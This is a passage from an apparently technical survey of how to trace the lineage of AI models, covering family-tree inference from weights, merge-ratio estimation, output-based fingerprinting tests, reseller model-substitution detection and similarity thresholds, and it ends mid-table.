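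Neither measure gives the direction of descent, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. If A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 1.41 apart, then B lies between the other two. But A could be the grandparent of C, C could be the grandparent of A, or B could be the parent of both.

### Finding the direction of descent

MoTHer, the method that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen propose, infers direction from how many extreme values the weights contain. It measures this with the kurtosis,

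mean of (w − μ)⁴ / (mean of (w − μ)²)²

where w is a weight and μ is the average weight in the layer. Eight weights made up of four 1s and four −1s have a kurtosis of 1. Six zeros, a 2 and a −2 have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4. In the models they tested, kurtosis rose almost steadily during pretraining and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning, so a parent should have a higher kurtosis than its fine-tuned child.

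To build a tree, MoTHer scores every possible parent-child pair by the distance between the two models' weights. It adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance if the kurtosis indicates the reverse order. A standard algorithm then picks one parent for every model except the root, avoiding loops and minimizing the total score.

The main test used four collections, each with 105 image-recognition models in five families. Each family had a base model, four children and sixteen grandchildren. A predicted link between two models counted as correct only if it also had the parent and child the right way round.

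| Collection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA with varying ranks | 1.00 |
| LoRA with a single rank | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.94 |
| Mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.83 |
| One larger family of 121 models in five generations | 0.79 |

MoTHer loses little accuracy when a model's weights are pruned. In a separate test, setting the smallest 90% of weights to zero lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.85.

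Its assumptions are harder to satisfy. The method requires the number of families as an input and allows each model only one parent. It also requires knowing whether each model's last training was general or specialised, because this determines whether kurtosis should have risen or fallen. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, Horwitz and colleagues treated the later versions as more general and recovered three of the four links. Treating them as specialised would have reversed the interpretation of the kurtosis evidence. Continued pretraining can be either general or specialised, so in a dispute over it the examiner may not know how to interpret the kurtosis.

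### Family trees on a real hosting site

MoTHer did much worse on models uploaded to Hugging Face by the public. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) compared it with a new method on three model families, using the uploaders' records as the correct answers. The simplest baseline always predicts the most common parent.

| Family | Most common parent | MoTHer | Model Atlas method |
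|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.0% | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.0% | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 36.8% | 50.5% | 85.1% |

The Atlas method relies on patterns in how people publish models. Across more than 400,000 documented links, 99.73% of parents had an earlier upload date than their children, so the method uses the dates to decide which model is the parent. Only 0.59% of quantized models had children, so the method never names a quantized model as a parent, even though a quantized copy is almost as close to the true children as the original is. Without this rule, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80.4% to 36.6%.

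Dates also help when distances alone would suggest the wrong parent. Fine-tuning a model many times with slightly different settings produces siblings that may be closer to one another than to their parent. Saving a model repeatedly during one training run produces a chain, in which each version descends from the one before. The method looks at a model's five nearest neighbours. If those closest in weights are also closest in time, it treats them as a chain and links the model to the nearest. Otherwise it links the model to the oldest of the five.

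These rules work better for cataloguing models than for settling disputes over their origin. An upload date shows when someone published a file, not when they trained the model, and a thief may publish a stolen model before its owner does. The true parent may also be missing. Of 33,870 parent models that uploaders named, 1,612 were no longer on the site. A tree-building program will still assign a parent to each of their children, usually the closest relative still available.

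### Direction without upload dates

When the dates of two related models are in doubt, a third model from the same family, called the witness, can help show how they are related. For each disputed model, *Witness Overlap* (2026) calculates the cosine between the weight change leading to the other disputed model and the one leading to the witness. Suppose the disputed models are a parent and its child, the witness is another child of the same parent, and the two children's changes from the parent are uncorrelated. Measured from the parent, the cosine is 0. Measured from the disputed child, both changes include undoing that child's own training, so the cosine is 0.71 if the two children's changes are equally large. The model with the lower cosine is therefore the parent. If all three models are siblings, the cosine is 0.5 from both disputed models.

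If the witness descends from the child, the same calculation gives 0.71 from the parent and 0 from the child, so the rule identifies the wrong model as the parent. An examiner should try several witnesses and be cautious if they lead to different parents.

Training data can also reveal direction. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and later descendants inherit some of that increase. TRACE-Edge, the method that Ogawa and colleagues propose, measures how the average log-probability changes between two models on examples from each task. It scores a possible parent as

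largest increase − the greater of the second-largest increase and the largest decrease

If moving from the candidate to the suspect raises the result for mathematics by 0.5 and leaves other tasks unchanged, the score is 0.5. If the candidate is the suspect's grandparent, the results might rise by 0.5 for mathematics and 0.3 for translation, giving a score of 0.2. If the candidate is the suspect's child, the result for the child's task might fall by 0.5, giving a score of −0.5.

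In the 25 families, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74% of models when it used the actual training examples. With new examples from the same datasets, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with about 16% for random guessing. The method also requires knowledge of the root of each tree and every task the developers used. An examiner who knows the root and has the weights could do better by measuring distances between models. Ogawa and colleagues recovered every link that way, and the root gives the direction of each link because the arrows can only point away from it. TRACE-Edge is more useful when the owner provides probabilities but not weights.

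### Separating a merge into its parents

A merged model has at least two parents, so none of these trees can represent it properly. The Atlas method allows several parents but takes them from the model's documentation when there is any. Merging is too common to ignore, especially among language models, where Horwitz and colleagues found it about 35 times as often as among vision models.

Cosines can identify the parents of a merge if those parents are unrelated. A small MoTHer experiment averaged pairs of unrelated image-recognition models, fine-tuned the results and correctly identified both parents every time. But the cosines did not show how much each parent had contributed. One equal average of two models had cosines of 0.976 and 0.192 with its parents, probably because one parent's weights were about five times as large as the other's.

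The parents of most merged language models are fine-tunes of one base, so their cosines with the merged model are all close to 1. Bin Adil and Aamir instead calculate the proportions from the small changes that distinguish the parents. Let x₀ be the sampled weights of the base, x₁ and x₂ those of the two parents, and y those of the merged model. For a linear merge,

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where the shares α₀, α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. modelDNA samples all four models at the same positions, so an equation that holds for the full matrices also holds for the samples. Replacing α₀ with 1 − α₁ − α₂ gives

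y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

A least-squares fit then finds the α₁ and α₂ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the two sides.

The following example has four sampled weights. Someone has merged 70% of parent A with 30% of parent B:

| Base | Parent A | Parent B | Merged model | A − base | B − base | Merged − base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 100 | 100.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
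| −80 | −80 | −78 | −79.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 62 | 60 | 61.4 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 39 | 39.7 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |

The columns for parents A and B have a cosine of 0.99996, but after subtracting the base, their cosine is 0. Because the two changes don't overlap, each parent's share is a ratio of dot products. A's share is (1 × 0.7 + 2 × 1.4) / (1² + 2²) = 0.7, and B's is (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / (2² + 1²) = 0.3. These sum to 1, so the base's share is 0.

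The subtraction works because the shares are constrained to sum to 1, so subtracting the base from the merged model is the same as subtracting it from every parent. This removes the part that all the models have in common, and the fit only has to distinguish the changes. Changes from separate fine-tuning runs are usually close to uncorrelated.

Bin Adil and Aamir report that a fit without the constraint returns noise. In exact arithmetic, dropping the constraint should often make little difference, because the large common part already forces the shares to add up to almost 1. But without it, a computer has to find small differences between long, nearly parallel columns, which magnifies rounding errors.

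Errors in the weights also affect the estimated shares. In the example, rounding the merged model's weights to whole numbers changes the shares to 0.6 and 0.4, but with half a million samples per type of matrix, such errors mostly average out.

### How linear real merges are

Simple averaging and task arithmetic are both exactly linear. Task arithmetic starts from the base model and adds a chosen multiple of each parent's change from it. Spherical interpolation, or slerp, follows an arc between the parents instead of a straight line, but the difference is small when the parents are similar. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, the halfway point gives each parent a share of 0.501 instead of 0.5.

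Two other popular methods, TIES and DARE, are linear only on average. TIES drops weight changes that conflict in sign, and DARE deletes a random selection of changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. As a result, no linear mixture of the parents can reproduce the merged model exactly.

A merge can also use different proportions in different parts of the model. *Darwin Family* (2026), for example, describes a method that searches for a separate mixing ratio for each weight matrix. One set of shares for the whole model would hide these differences, so modelDNA also fits each layer and each type of matrix separately.

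### Tests against published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir can check their results against the merge settings that some developers publish. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two Mistral fine-tunes. According to its recipe, the share of one parent in the attention matrices starts at 0, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and reaches 1 in the last layer. Its share in the feed-forward matrices follows the opposite curve. The recovered shares correlated at 0.999 with the published attention curve and at 0.970 with the feed-forward curve. The largest error for attention was 0.048. The feed-forward fit was visibly wrong only in the first layer, where the parents are almost identical and many mixtures would give the same weights.

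The overall fit for this model was 0.644 and 0.356, although both published curves average 0.5, probably because least squares gives more influence to matrices where the parents differ more. An examiner who reported only the overall figures would misdescribe the merge recipe.

Monarch-7B is a DARE-TIES merge of three related fine-tunes:

| Parent | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
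| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

The fit gave the base −0.01, close to the correct value of zero. modelDNA still labelled the model "ambiguous" rather than a merge, because it uses a separate measure, the gain, to decide whether a merge took place. The gain is the share of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. It is near 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge with later fine-tuning.

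An ordinary fine-tune of the same base can show a gain of about 0.25 without being a merge. Averaging two candidates partly cancels their changes, which brings the mixture closer to the base and so to any other fine-tune of it. If all the changes are equally large and uncorrelated, the squared error falls by a quarter, from 2 units to 1.5, a gain of 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require a gain of at least 0.30.

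Monarch's gain was only 0.219. DARE had kept a random 60% of each parent's changes and scaled them up, which adds random error with about two thirds of the power of the original changes. Two of the parents also had changes with a correlation of 0.987, which makes the error in their individual shares about six times as large as it would be for uncorrelated changes. The estimated shares were still nearly right, but a threshold low enough to accept Monarch would also have accepted ordinary fine-tunes.

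The threshold may be too low for longer lists of candidates. By the same calculation, a suspect that is not a merge would show a gain of 0.33 if the candidates were three unrelated fine-tunes of the base. Listing the base as a candidate should prevent this, because the base alone would then fit as well as any mixture.

### When a parent is missing from the list

The fit always returns shares that add up to 1, even if the examiner has left out a parent. Without parent B in the four-weight example, the fit would give 70% to A and 30% to the base, and the only sign of B's contribution would be a remaining error.

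AlphaMonarch-7B, a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, shows the effect in a real model. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, modelDNA gave Monarch a share of 1.000 and reported a single parent. When the candidates included Monarch's ancestors but not Monarch itself, the tool gave one ancestor a share of 0.44. AlphaMonarch's developers had not mixed in that ancestor directly; the share reflected the merge that had produced Monarch a generation earlier. modelDNA did not classify AlphaMonarch as a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares could have accused the wrong people.

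A public dispute in June 2026 concerned this kind of calculation. IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's IT company, had released Rio-3.5-Open-397B. Less than 24 hours after the model became popular, critics accused the company of repackaging Alibaba's Qwen, according to 财联社's *全球AI“黑马神话”一夜反转 被指套壳阿里千问* (2026). The user 00INDEX posted a complaint on the GitHub page of another model, Nex-N2, describing Rio's weights as a direct merge of about 60% Nex and 40% Qwen3.5.

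If those proportions hold at every weight, independent training could not plausibly explain them. But the equation doesn't show which model was derived from the other, because it can be rearranged to make Nex a combination of 1.67 parts Rio and −0.67 parts Qwen. Negative shares are unusual but possible, so the accusation also depends on showing that Nex existed first.

### American models with Chinese ancestors

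A publisher's name and country may reveal little about a model's ancestry. NVIDIA, an American company, built some of its Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from its own. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Cisco and VAIL, tested whether these origins were still detectable. VAIL is a company that compares models by their behaviour.

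Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compared the weights of each Nemotron model with those of the other models in a catalogue of 184, and the researchers counted the Qwen models among the 15 most similar. VAIL ran the models on fixed inputs, derived a fingerprint for each from its output scores, and counted the Qwen models among the 100 nearest in a catalogue of 1,159.

| Origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour |
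|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Expected from Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order, and randomly shuffling the group labels almost never produced as clear an order (p = 0.00001 and 0.00002). But many of the models are variants from the same series, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had no more Qwen neighbours than expected.

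The behavioural method also found more Qwen neighbours than expected for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen models without sharing their weights. Chang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues.

The group averages are of limited use for judging a single model. When models were compared by weights, a Nemotron model built on Qwen had an average of about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, compared with 1.8 expected by chance. But the Qwen share of neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% across these models, and the range was the same for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. Part of this overlap may come from labelling models by publisher, which means that a Qwen-based Nemotron model counts as NVIDIA's when it is the neighbour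 of another.

A buyer who wants to know whether a particular model descends from Qwen would learn more by comparing it directly with Qwen models of the same size. Cisco also advises buyers to ask vendors which base weights, teacher models and major datasets they used. The answers could reveal influences that a comparison of weights would miss, such as training data that another model generated.

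## When only the model's outputs can be seen

A company that copies a model can run it behind a paid service and never release the weights. An examiner can then see only the replies, sometimes with token probabilities. Shuffling or rotating the weights doesn't hinder the examiner here, since it leaves the replies unchanged. The examiner usually still has full access to the known model, because its owner is normally the one who suspects a copy.

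### Counting matching tokens

The simplest test is to give both models the same unfinished sentences and count how often they continue with the same token. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses sentences with many plausible continuations, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Almost every model would continue "To be or not to" in the same way, so a match on that sentence would be no evidence that the models are related.

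Unrelated models still match fairly often. Among the 57 small base models in one of their benchmarks, two models chose the same token 33% of the time on average. The highest figure was 64%, for two sizes of GPT-2. The examiner therefore also compares the suspect with control models, which are similar models known not to be its ancestors. If the suspect matches the known model on a share μ of T sentences and a control on a share μ꜀, then

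z = (μ − μ꜀) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where m is the average of the two shares. A z of 1.64 or more corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 or less. With several controls, one of these comparisons could succeed by luck, so the test uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits for the smaller p-values. The suspect counts as derived only if every comparison passes.

Suppose a suspect matches the known model on 480 of 1,000 sentences:

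| Control model | Matches with the suspect | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | 6.83 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.017 |
| B | 350 | 5.90 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.025 |
| C | 450 | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Control C is too close, so the test doesn't report a match. If the examiner used 3,000 sentences and the shares stayed the same, z for control C would rise to 2.33, its p-value would drop to 0.01, and the test would report a match.

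More sentences make smaller differences significant, whatever caused them. Nikolić and colleagues saw this in two benchmarks, one with 100 derivatives of ten models of 1 to 4 billion weights, and one with 383 parent-child pairs of smaller models. Precision is the share of reported parents that were correct:

| Sentences | Precision, larger models | True positive rate, larger models | Precision, smaller models | True positive rate, smaller models |
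|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

These figures mostly cover fine-tuned models, with no separate results for quantized or merged ones. All 100 suspects in the first benchmark are derived models, so a mistake there means naming the wrong parent, not labelling an independent model as derived.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which include specialised medical and programming models. Nikolić and colleagues also reduced the number of sentences needed by picking ones on which the base models disagreed. This cut the average match between base models from 33% to 6%, and 500 such sentences worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

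The p-value in this test accounts for chance in the choice of sentences, but not for independent models agreeing because their developers trained them on similar text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* gives an example with two Pythia models of 1.4 billion weights, trained separately on two versions of the same collection. The two models chose the same token 79.8% of the time, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune only 77.1% of the time. The closest control reached 64.5%, so the test would have declared the independent pair related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The prompts came from the training collection, which probably raised all the scores, but better prompts wouldn't remove the effect of shared data.

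### Questions the known model gets wrong

Good models tend to give the same right answers, so shared wrong answers are better evidence of a common origin. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and shows each one to the known model four times, with its four options in a different order each time. It keeps a question if the known model picks the same wrong option in more than half of the orders and an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, picks that option less than half the time. From these it selects 40, favouring questions where the known model strongly prefers its wrong answer and Phi rarely gives it.

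Before putting the 40 questions to the suspect, the examiner tries six question formats on 100 other questions to find one that the suspect answers clearly. The suspect then answers the 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the known model's. The whole test takes about 760 short requests and needs only the suspect's text output.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with its base model on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10. On 40 random questions the figures were 32 and 21, a much smaller gap.

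The main test used the same seven model families and the same numbers of pairs as Tang and colleagues' 56-model comparison, so its unrelated pairs were equally limited in variety. At a false positive rate of 1%, Stemma identified 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). With random questions it would have identified 14%. TrFP, which needs the suspect's activations, made no errors in Tang and colleagues' comparison, so restricting the examiner to text seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

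Every family includes a merged and a quantized model, but Zhang and colleagues report only pooled results, so the 12 missed pairs could be spread evenly across the kinds of modification or concentrated in one.

### Prompts balanced between two words

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which looks for prompts that make the known model almost equally likely to output either of two words. The method uses 300 pairs of similar words, such as two animals or two colours. For each pair, the prompt asks for a random word and includes 20 added tokens, usually gibberish. An optimisation program adjusts those tokens until the model is likely to output one of the two words, with one only slightly more probable than the other.

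The part of the program's objective that keeps the two words close is

−log σ(z₁ − z₂) + ½|z₁ − z₂|

where z₁ and z₂ are the model's scores for the two words and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The first term rewards a preference for the first word, and the second penalises a large gap. Their sum is smallest when the scores are equal, so the program looks for near ties. An independent model has no reason to be close to a tie on the same strange input, let alone to lean the same way. A second part of the objective keeps all other words unlikely, so that small changes to the model don't replace both words with a third.

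The examiner records which word the suspect prefers for each pair and compares the 300 results with the known model's. The suspect counts as derived if the agreement is at least 1.64 standard deviations above the average for 13 unrelated models. If the service returns probabilities, one request per pair is enough. Otherwise Hu and colleagues repeat each request 100 times and count the words, which takes 30,000 requests. These are the results from text alone, for 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized models:

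| Known model | Fine-tuned models caught | Quantized copies caught | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 94.4% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 89.3% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 81.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96.1% | 88.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 86.7% | 90.0% | 0% |

LLMPrint also identified 64 of 70 merged models that included Llama 3-8B. The models it missed had often lost ability. For example, the missed fine-tunes of Mistral scored about 22 points lower than the original on MMLU. Using token probabilities gave broadly similar detection rates, and the 20 most likely tokens were almost as useful as the full list.

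Thirteen unrelated models are few to base a threshold on. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of repetitions from 100 to 200, which should have made the measurements more accurate, the false positive rate for Llama 3-8B rose to 9.3%.

Zhang and colleagues got a much worse AUC of 0.52 from LLMPrint in the Stemma comparison. They used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and 200 optimisation steps instead of 1,000, because the full version would have taken more than 240 days on one graphics processor. The shorter optimisation probably doesn't fully explain the worse result, since Hu and colleagues still caught 91% of Llama 3-8B's fine-tunes with 200 steps. Differences in how the suspects received the prompts may have mattered more.

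Other methods search for prompts that make the known model give a particular reply. *SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by optimising each prompt for Llama 2-7B and a pruned version of it at the same time, under two chat formats. The prompts worked 98% of the time on Llama 2-7B and 56% on Vicuna, but only 12% on Code Llama and 4% on Llemma. On eight merges with WizardMath, they worked 52% to 94% of the time. The prompts thus rarely work after long further training, although Zhu and colleagues found in their tests that Llemma's weights were unmistakably related to Llama 2's.

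### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* uses the fact that models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so the order is random and specific to one training run. If a suspect model gives higher probabilities to passages that came later in the known model's training, it must have some connection to that run.

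Some passages are easier to predict than others, which can hide the effect. The examiner therefore subtracts the log-probability that an independent reference model gives to the same passage:

| Position in training | Suspect's log-probability | Reference model's log-probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −2.11 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3.00 | −3.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.50 | −1.52 | 0.02 |
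| 4 | −2.40 | −2.44 | 0.04 |

The suspect's log-probabilities have a rank correlation of 0 with the training order, but the differences have a correlation of 0.8. With four passages, this could easily be chance, because 4 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation at least as high. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations above zero.

The p-value is exact if the known model's developer shuffled the data and the suspect is independent of the training run. This holds whatever the data contained, even if both models trained on the same text, so the two Pythia models that produced a wrong result in the token-matching test don't cause one here. The method also uncovered a probable labelling mistake. A Pythia model described as trained on the deduplicated data matched the order of the non-deduplicated version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

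The main obstacle is that the examiner needs the training examples and their order, which most developers keep private. An owner can run the test internally, but outsiders could check the result only if the owner disclosed at least part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

The paper tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. All but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The fine-tunes included averages of several models, a simple form of merging, but no quantized copies.

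Longer training weakens the signal without removing it. The order of the data in OLMo-7B's first training pass was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, a test using 256 million tokens of text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

Such tests need many requests. The tests on the Pythia models used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens according to the paper's appendix, but 100,000 tokens in all according to its main text. The paper estimates that one test of a commercial service would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. If the service returns only text, the examiner can ask for the next token after each passage and check whether it matches the training data. Doing this once for each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B.

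An examiner can also work from text someone else has collected, such as posts by a social media account. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the known model on reshuffled data, then checks whether the original model gives the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from an unmodified OLMo 2-7B, the median p-value was about 0.001, but this version loses its power even after moderate fine-tuning.

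### The geometry of the output layer

If a service returns a probability for every token, the outputs also carry a geometric signature. To choose the next token, a model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix W, which has one row per token. The result is a list of scores called logits. In Llama 2-7B, W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so each list of scores depends on only 4,096 numbers, and every list the model can produce lies in the same 4,096-dimensional subspace. Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta proposed using this subspace to identify models in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

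The service returns probabilities, whose logarithms equal the logits plus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the average logarithm removes that constant. Suppose a model has three tokens and its W is the single column (2, 1, −3). After the subtraction, every output is a multiple of that column, such as (4, 2, −6) or (−1, −0.5, 1.5). If fine-tuning changes the column to (2.1, 0.9, −3.0), the part of each output perpendicular to the original column is about 4% of the output's length. For an unrelated model with the column (1, −3, 2), the figure is 87%.

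An exact fit shows that two models have output layers that are identical or differ only by a reversible rewrite. This may identify a single checkpoint, since full fine-tuning normally changes W. But developers who use LoRA often train only the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the whole family keeps the original subspace. Merging and quantization shift the subspace slightly if they change W. A close but inexact fit could therefore be evidence of descent, though the examiner would need to set a threshold using unrelated models with the same vocabulary.

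The final normalisation, RMSNorm, gives every vector the same length, which puts the vectors on a sphere. The learned gains and W then stretch that sphere into an ellipsoid within the subspace. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this ellipsoid as the model's signature. The ellipsoid is more specific to one checkpoint than the subspace is, because changing the gains alters it even if W stays the same.

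An owner who has W could in principle check a suspect model with one complete output. But complete outputs are hard to get, because services that offer probabilities usually return them for only the 20 or so most likely tokens.

### Different outputs from the same weights

An operator can change a model's outputs without changing its weights. Most chat services insert the user's message into a template with special markers, and some templates add a system prompt. Qwen2.5's default system prompt, for example, identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba.

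In the Stemma comparison, counting matching tokens gave an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text. When chat models received the same text inside their usual templates, the AUC dropped to 0.556, barely better than guessing. Stemma's AUC was about 0.97 in both cases, probably because a template affects a model's wording more than its choice between four fixed answers.

Zhang and colleagues also ran each of seven chat models under 11 other settings. These included a safety prompt, an instruction to imitate Stephen Hawking, requests for step-by-step reasoning, added search results and different degrees of randomness. Stemma caught 93.5% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best of four other methods caught 22.6%. Stemma's detection rate was higher than in the main test, but these models were easier to recognise because none had been further fine-tuned, merged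 or quantized.

Random sampling mainly increases the number of requests an examiner needs. To find a model's most likely next token, the examiner can repeat the request and take the most common reply. Rewording disrupts methods based on style more than random sampling does. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), having another model rephrase every message lowered the AUC by 0.10, though it was still 0.94 with ten pairs of conversations.

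### What earlier messages do to a fingerprint

A model also adapts to the conversation so far. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied resellers that offer access to expensive models. A dishonest reseller could send the first four messages of a conversation to the model the customer paid for and the rest to a cheaper one. Later messages cost the most because each request includes the whole conversation, so the switch saves 52–61% of the bill.

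Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing, then tested whether it could detect replies that did not come from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of genuine Sonnet replies. The classifier flagged 97% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but 72% when DeepSeek took over from Sonnet after four messages. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

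The substitutes were imitating the style of the earlier replies. When Tian had a third model restate those replies in its own words, much of the effect disappeared. Rewriting them in another model's style made the substitute's replies more like that model's instead. Training the classifier on such conversations raised detection of DeepSeek to 83%, but detection of Haiku to only 62%.

Asking short questions with random answers, such as a request for a digit, still detected every substitute. But it also flagged genuine models as substitutes, because long conversations change these answers too. Gemma-3-27B chose the digit 3 in 94% of new conversations, but 7 in 77% of long ones. When the threshold was set using new conversations, the test wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and Gemma in all of them.

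Tian's remedy, LINEUP, compares replies to the same conversation. At each message it checks, the examiner sends the full history to the official model several times and ranks the reseller's reply among the official replies by how typical of that model it looks. If the reseller uses the same model and settings, every rank is equally likely. With m official replies, the p-value is

u = (number of official replies that look less typical + V) / (m + 1)

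where V is a random number between 0 and 1 (ties need a small adjustment). With four official replies, the least typical reply gets a p-value between 0 and 0.2, or 0.1 on average. One such result proves little. But four of them, each at 0.1, give 18.4 by Fisher's method, above the 15.5 needed for significance at 5%.

In tests with two commercial models and six substitutions, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and detected 81% of substitutions after four checked messages. That took 16 requests to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

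Tian tests whether a service is running a particular model, not whether its model descends from another, so it would be right to count a fine-tuned copy of Sonnet as a substitute. The lesson for lineage tests is to start new conversations or give both models the same history.

### Distillation and shared data

A distilled model may behave like its teacher without sharing any weights. It is uncertain how much this misleads output-based tests, because the benchmarks mostly don't cover this case. The "distilled" models in the Stemma comparison all started from the weights of their own family and were then trained on another model's answers, so recognising them doesn't show how the method would classify a distilled model that started from random weights.

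Indirect evidence suggests that the risk is real. Independent Pythia models came to agree closely just from training on the same text, and a teacher's answers are a much more direct influence. Training on another model's answers may also explain why Chang and colleagues found an unexpected likeness to Qwen in NVIDIA's own models. A model's statements about its own identity are even less reliable. Tian found that DeepSeek's model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, which could come from training on ChatGPT's answers or on web pages that mention ChatGPT.

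Distillation probably causes false matches more easily with some methods than with others. A student that learns a teacher's mistakes could score highly on Stemma, because Stemma uses questions the teacher gets wrong. LLMPrint may be safer, because ordinary training data would rarely include its strange prompts. The output-layer signature should also be fairly safe when the student learns from text, since the student has its own output matrix W. But a student trained to reproduce all the teacher's probabilities would be pushed towards the same subspace as the teacher.

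The training-order test's guarantee is exact only for suspects that are independent of the known model's training run. A distilled student isn't independent, because its training text came from a model that the run produced. The tests on collected text show that such text can carry traces of the training order. It isn't known whether a student inherits enough of these traces to be detected. If it does, the test could correctly reject independence with a very low p-value even though no weights were copied.

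Better prompts can't always distinguish a copy of a model from a student distilled from it. If the student imitated its teacher perfectly, both would produce the same outputs for every request, and no test based on outputs could tell the student from a copy. To settle the question, an examiner would need access to the suspect's weights or to reliable records of how its developers trained it.

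## How much similarity proves a copy

Comparing two models' weights, activations or answers usually produces a similarity score, and an examiner has to know how unrelated models score on the same method before deciding what score justifies an accusation. A score of 0.93 from AWM would be very strong evidence of copying, because no unrelated pair scored above 0.015 in AWM's tests. The same score from REEF would mean little, since some unrelated pairs scored above 0.95.

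### Choosing unrelated models for comparison

One common rule puts the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the average unrelated score:

τ = μ + zσ

where μ is that average and σ the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues use this rule for LLMPrint with z = 1.64. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 5% of unrelated models will exceed the threshold.

Similarity scores for unrelated models often don't follow a normal distribution, so a threshold that assumes one can fail. *Who Built This Model?* lists scores for 27 unrelated pairs, formed from eight base models of about 7 billion weights each. The correlations between their standard deviation curves, the measure used by Yoon and colleagues, average 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.17. A threshold 1.65 standard deviations above that average would be 1.02, and since a correlation can't exceed 1, it would never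 flag anything. A threshold between 0.956 and 0.997 would work, at least for light fine-tunes, because the highest unrelated score was 0.956 and all 20 fine-tuned models scored at least 0.997 against their bases.

The choice of unrelated models matters even more than the rule. Six of the eight base models broadly follow the design of Llama, while Gemma and Falcon differ from it more:

| Unrelated pairs | Number | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
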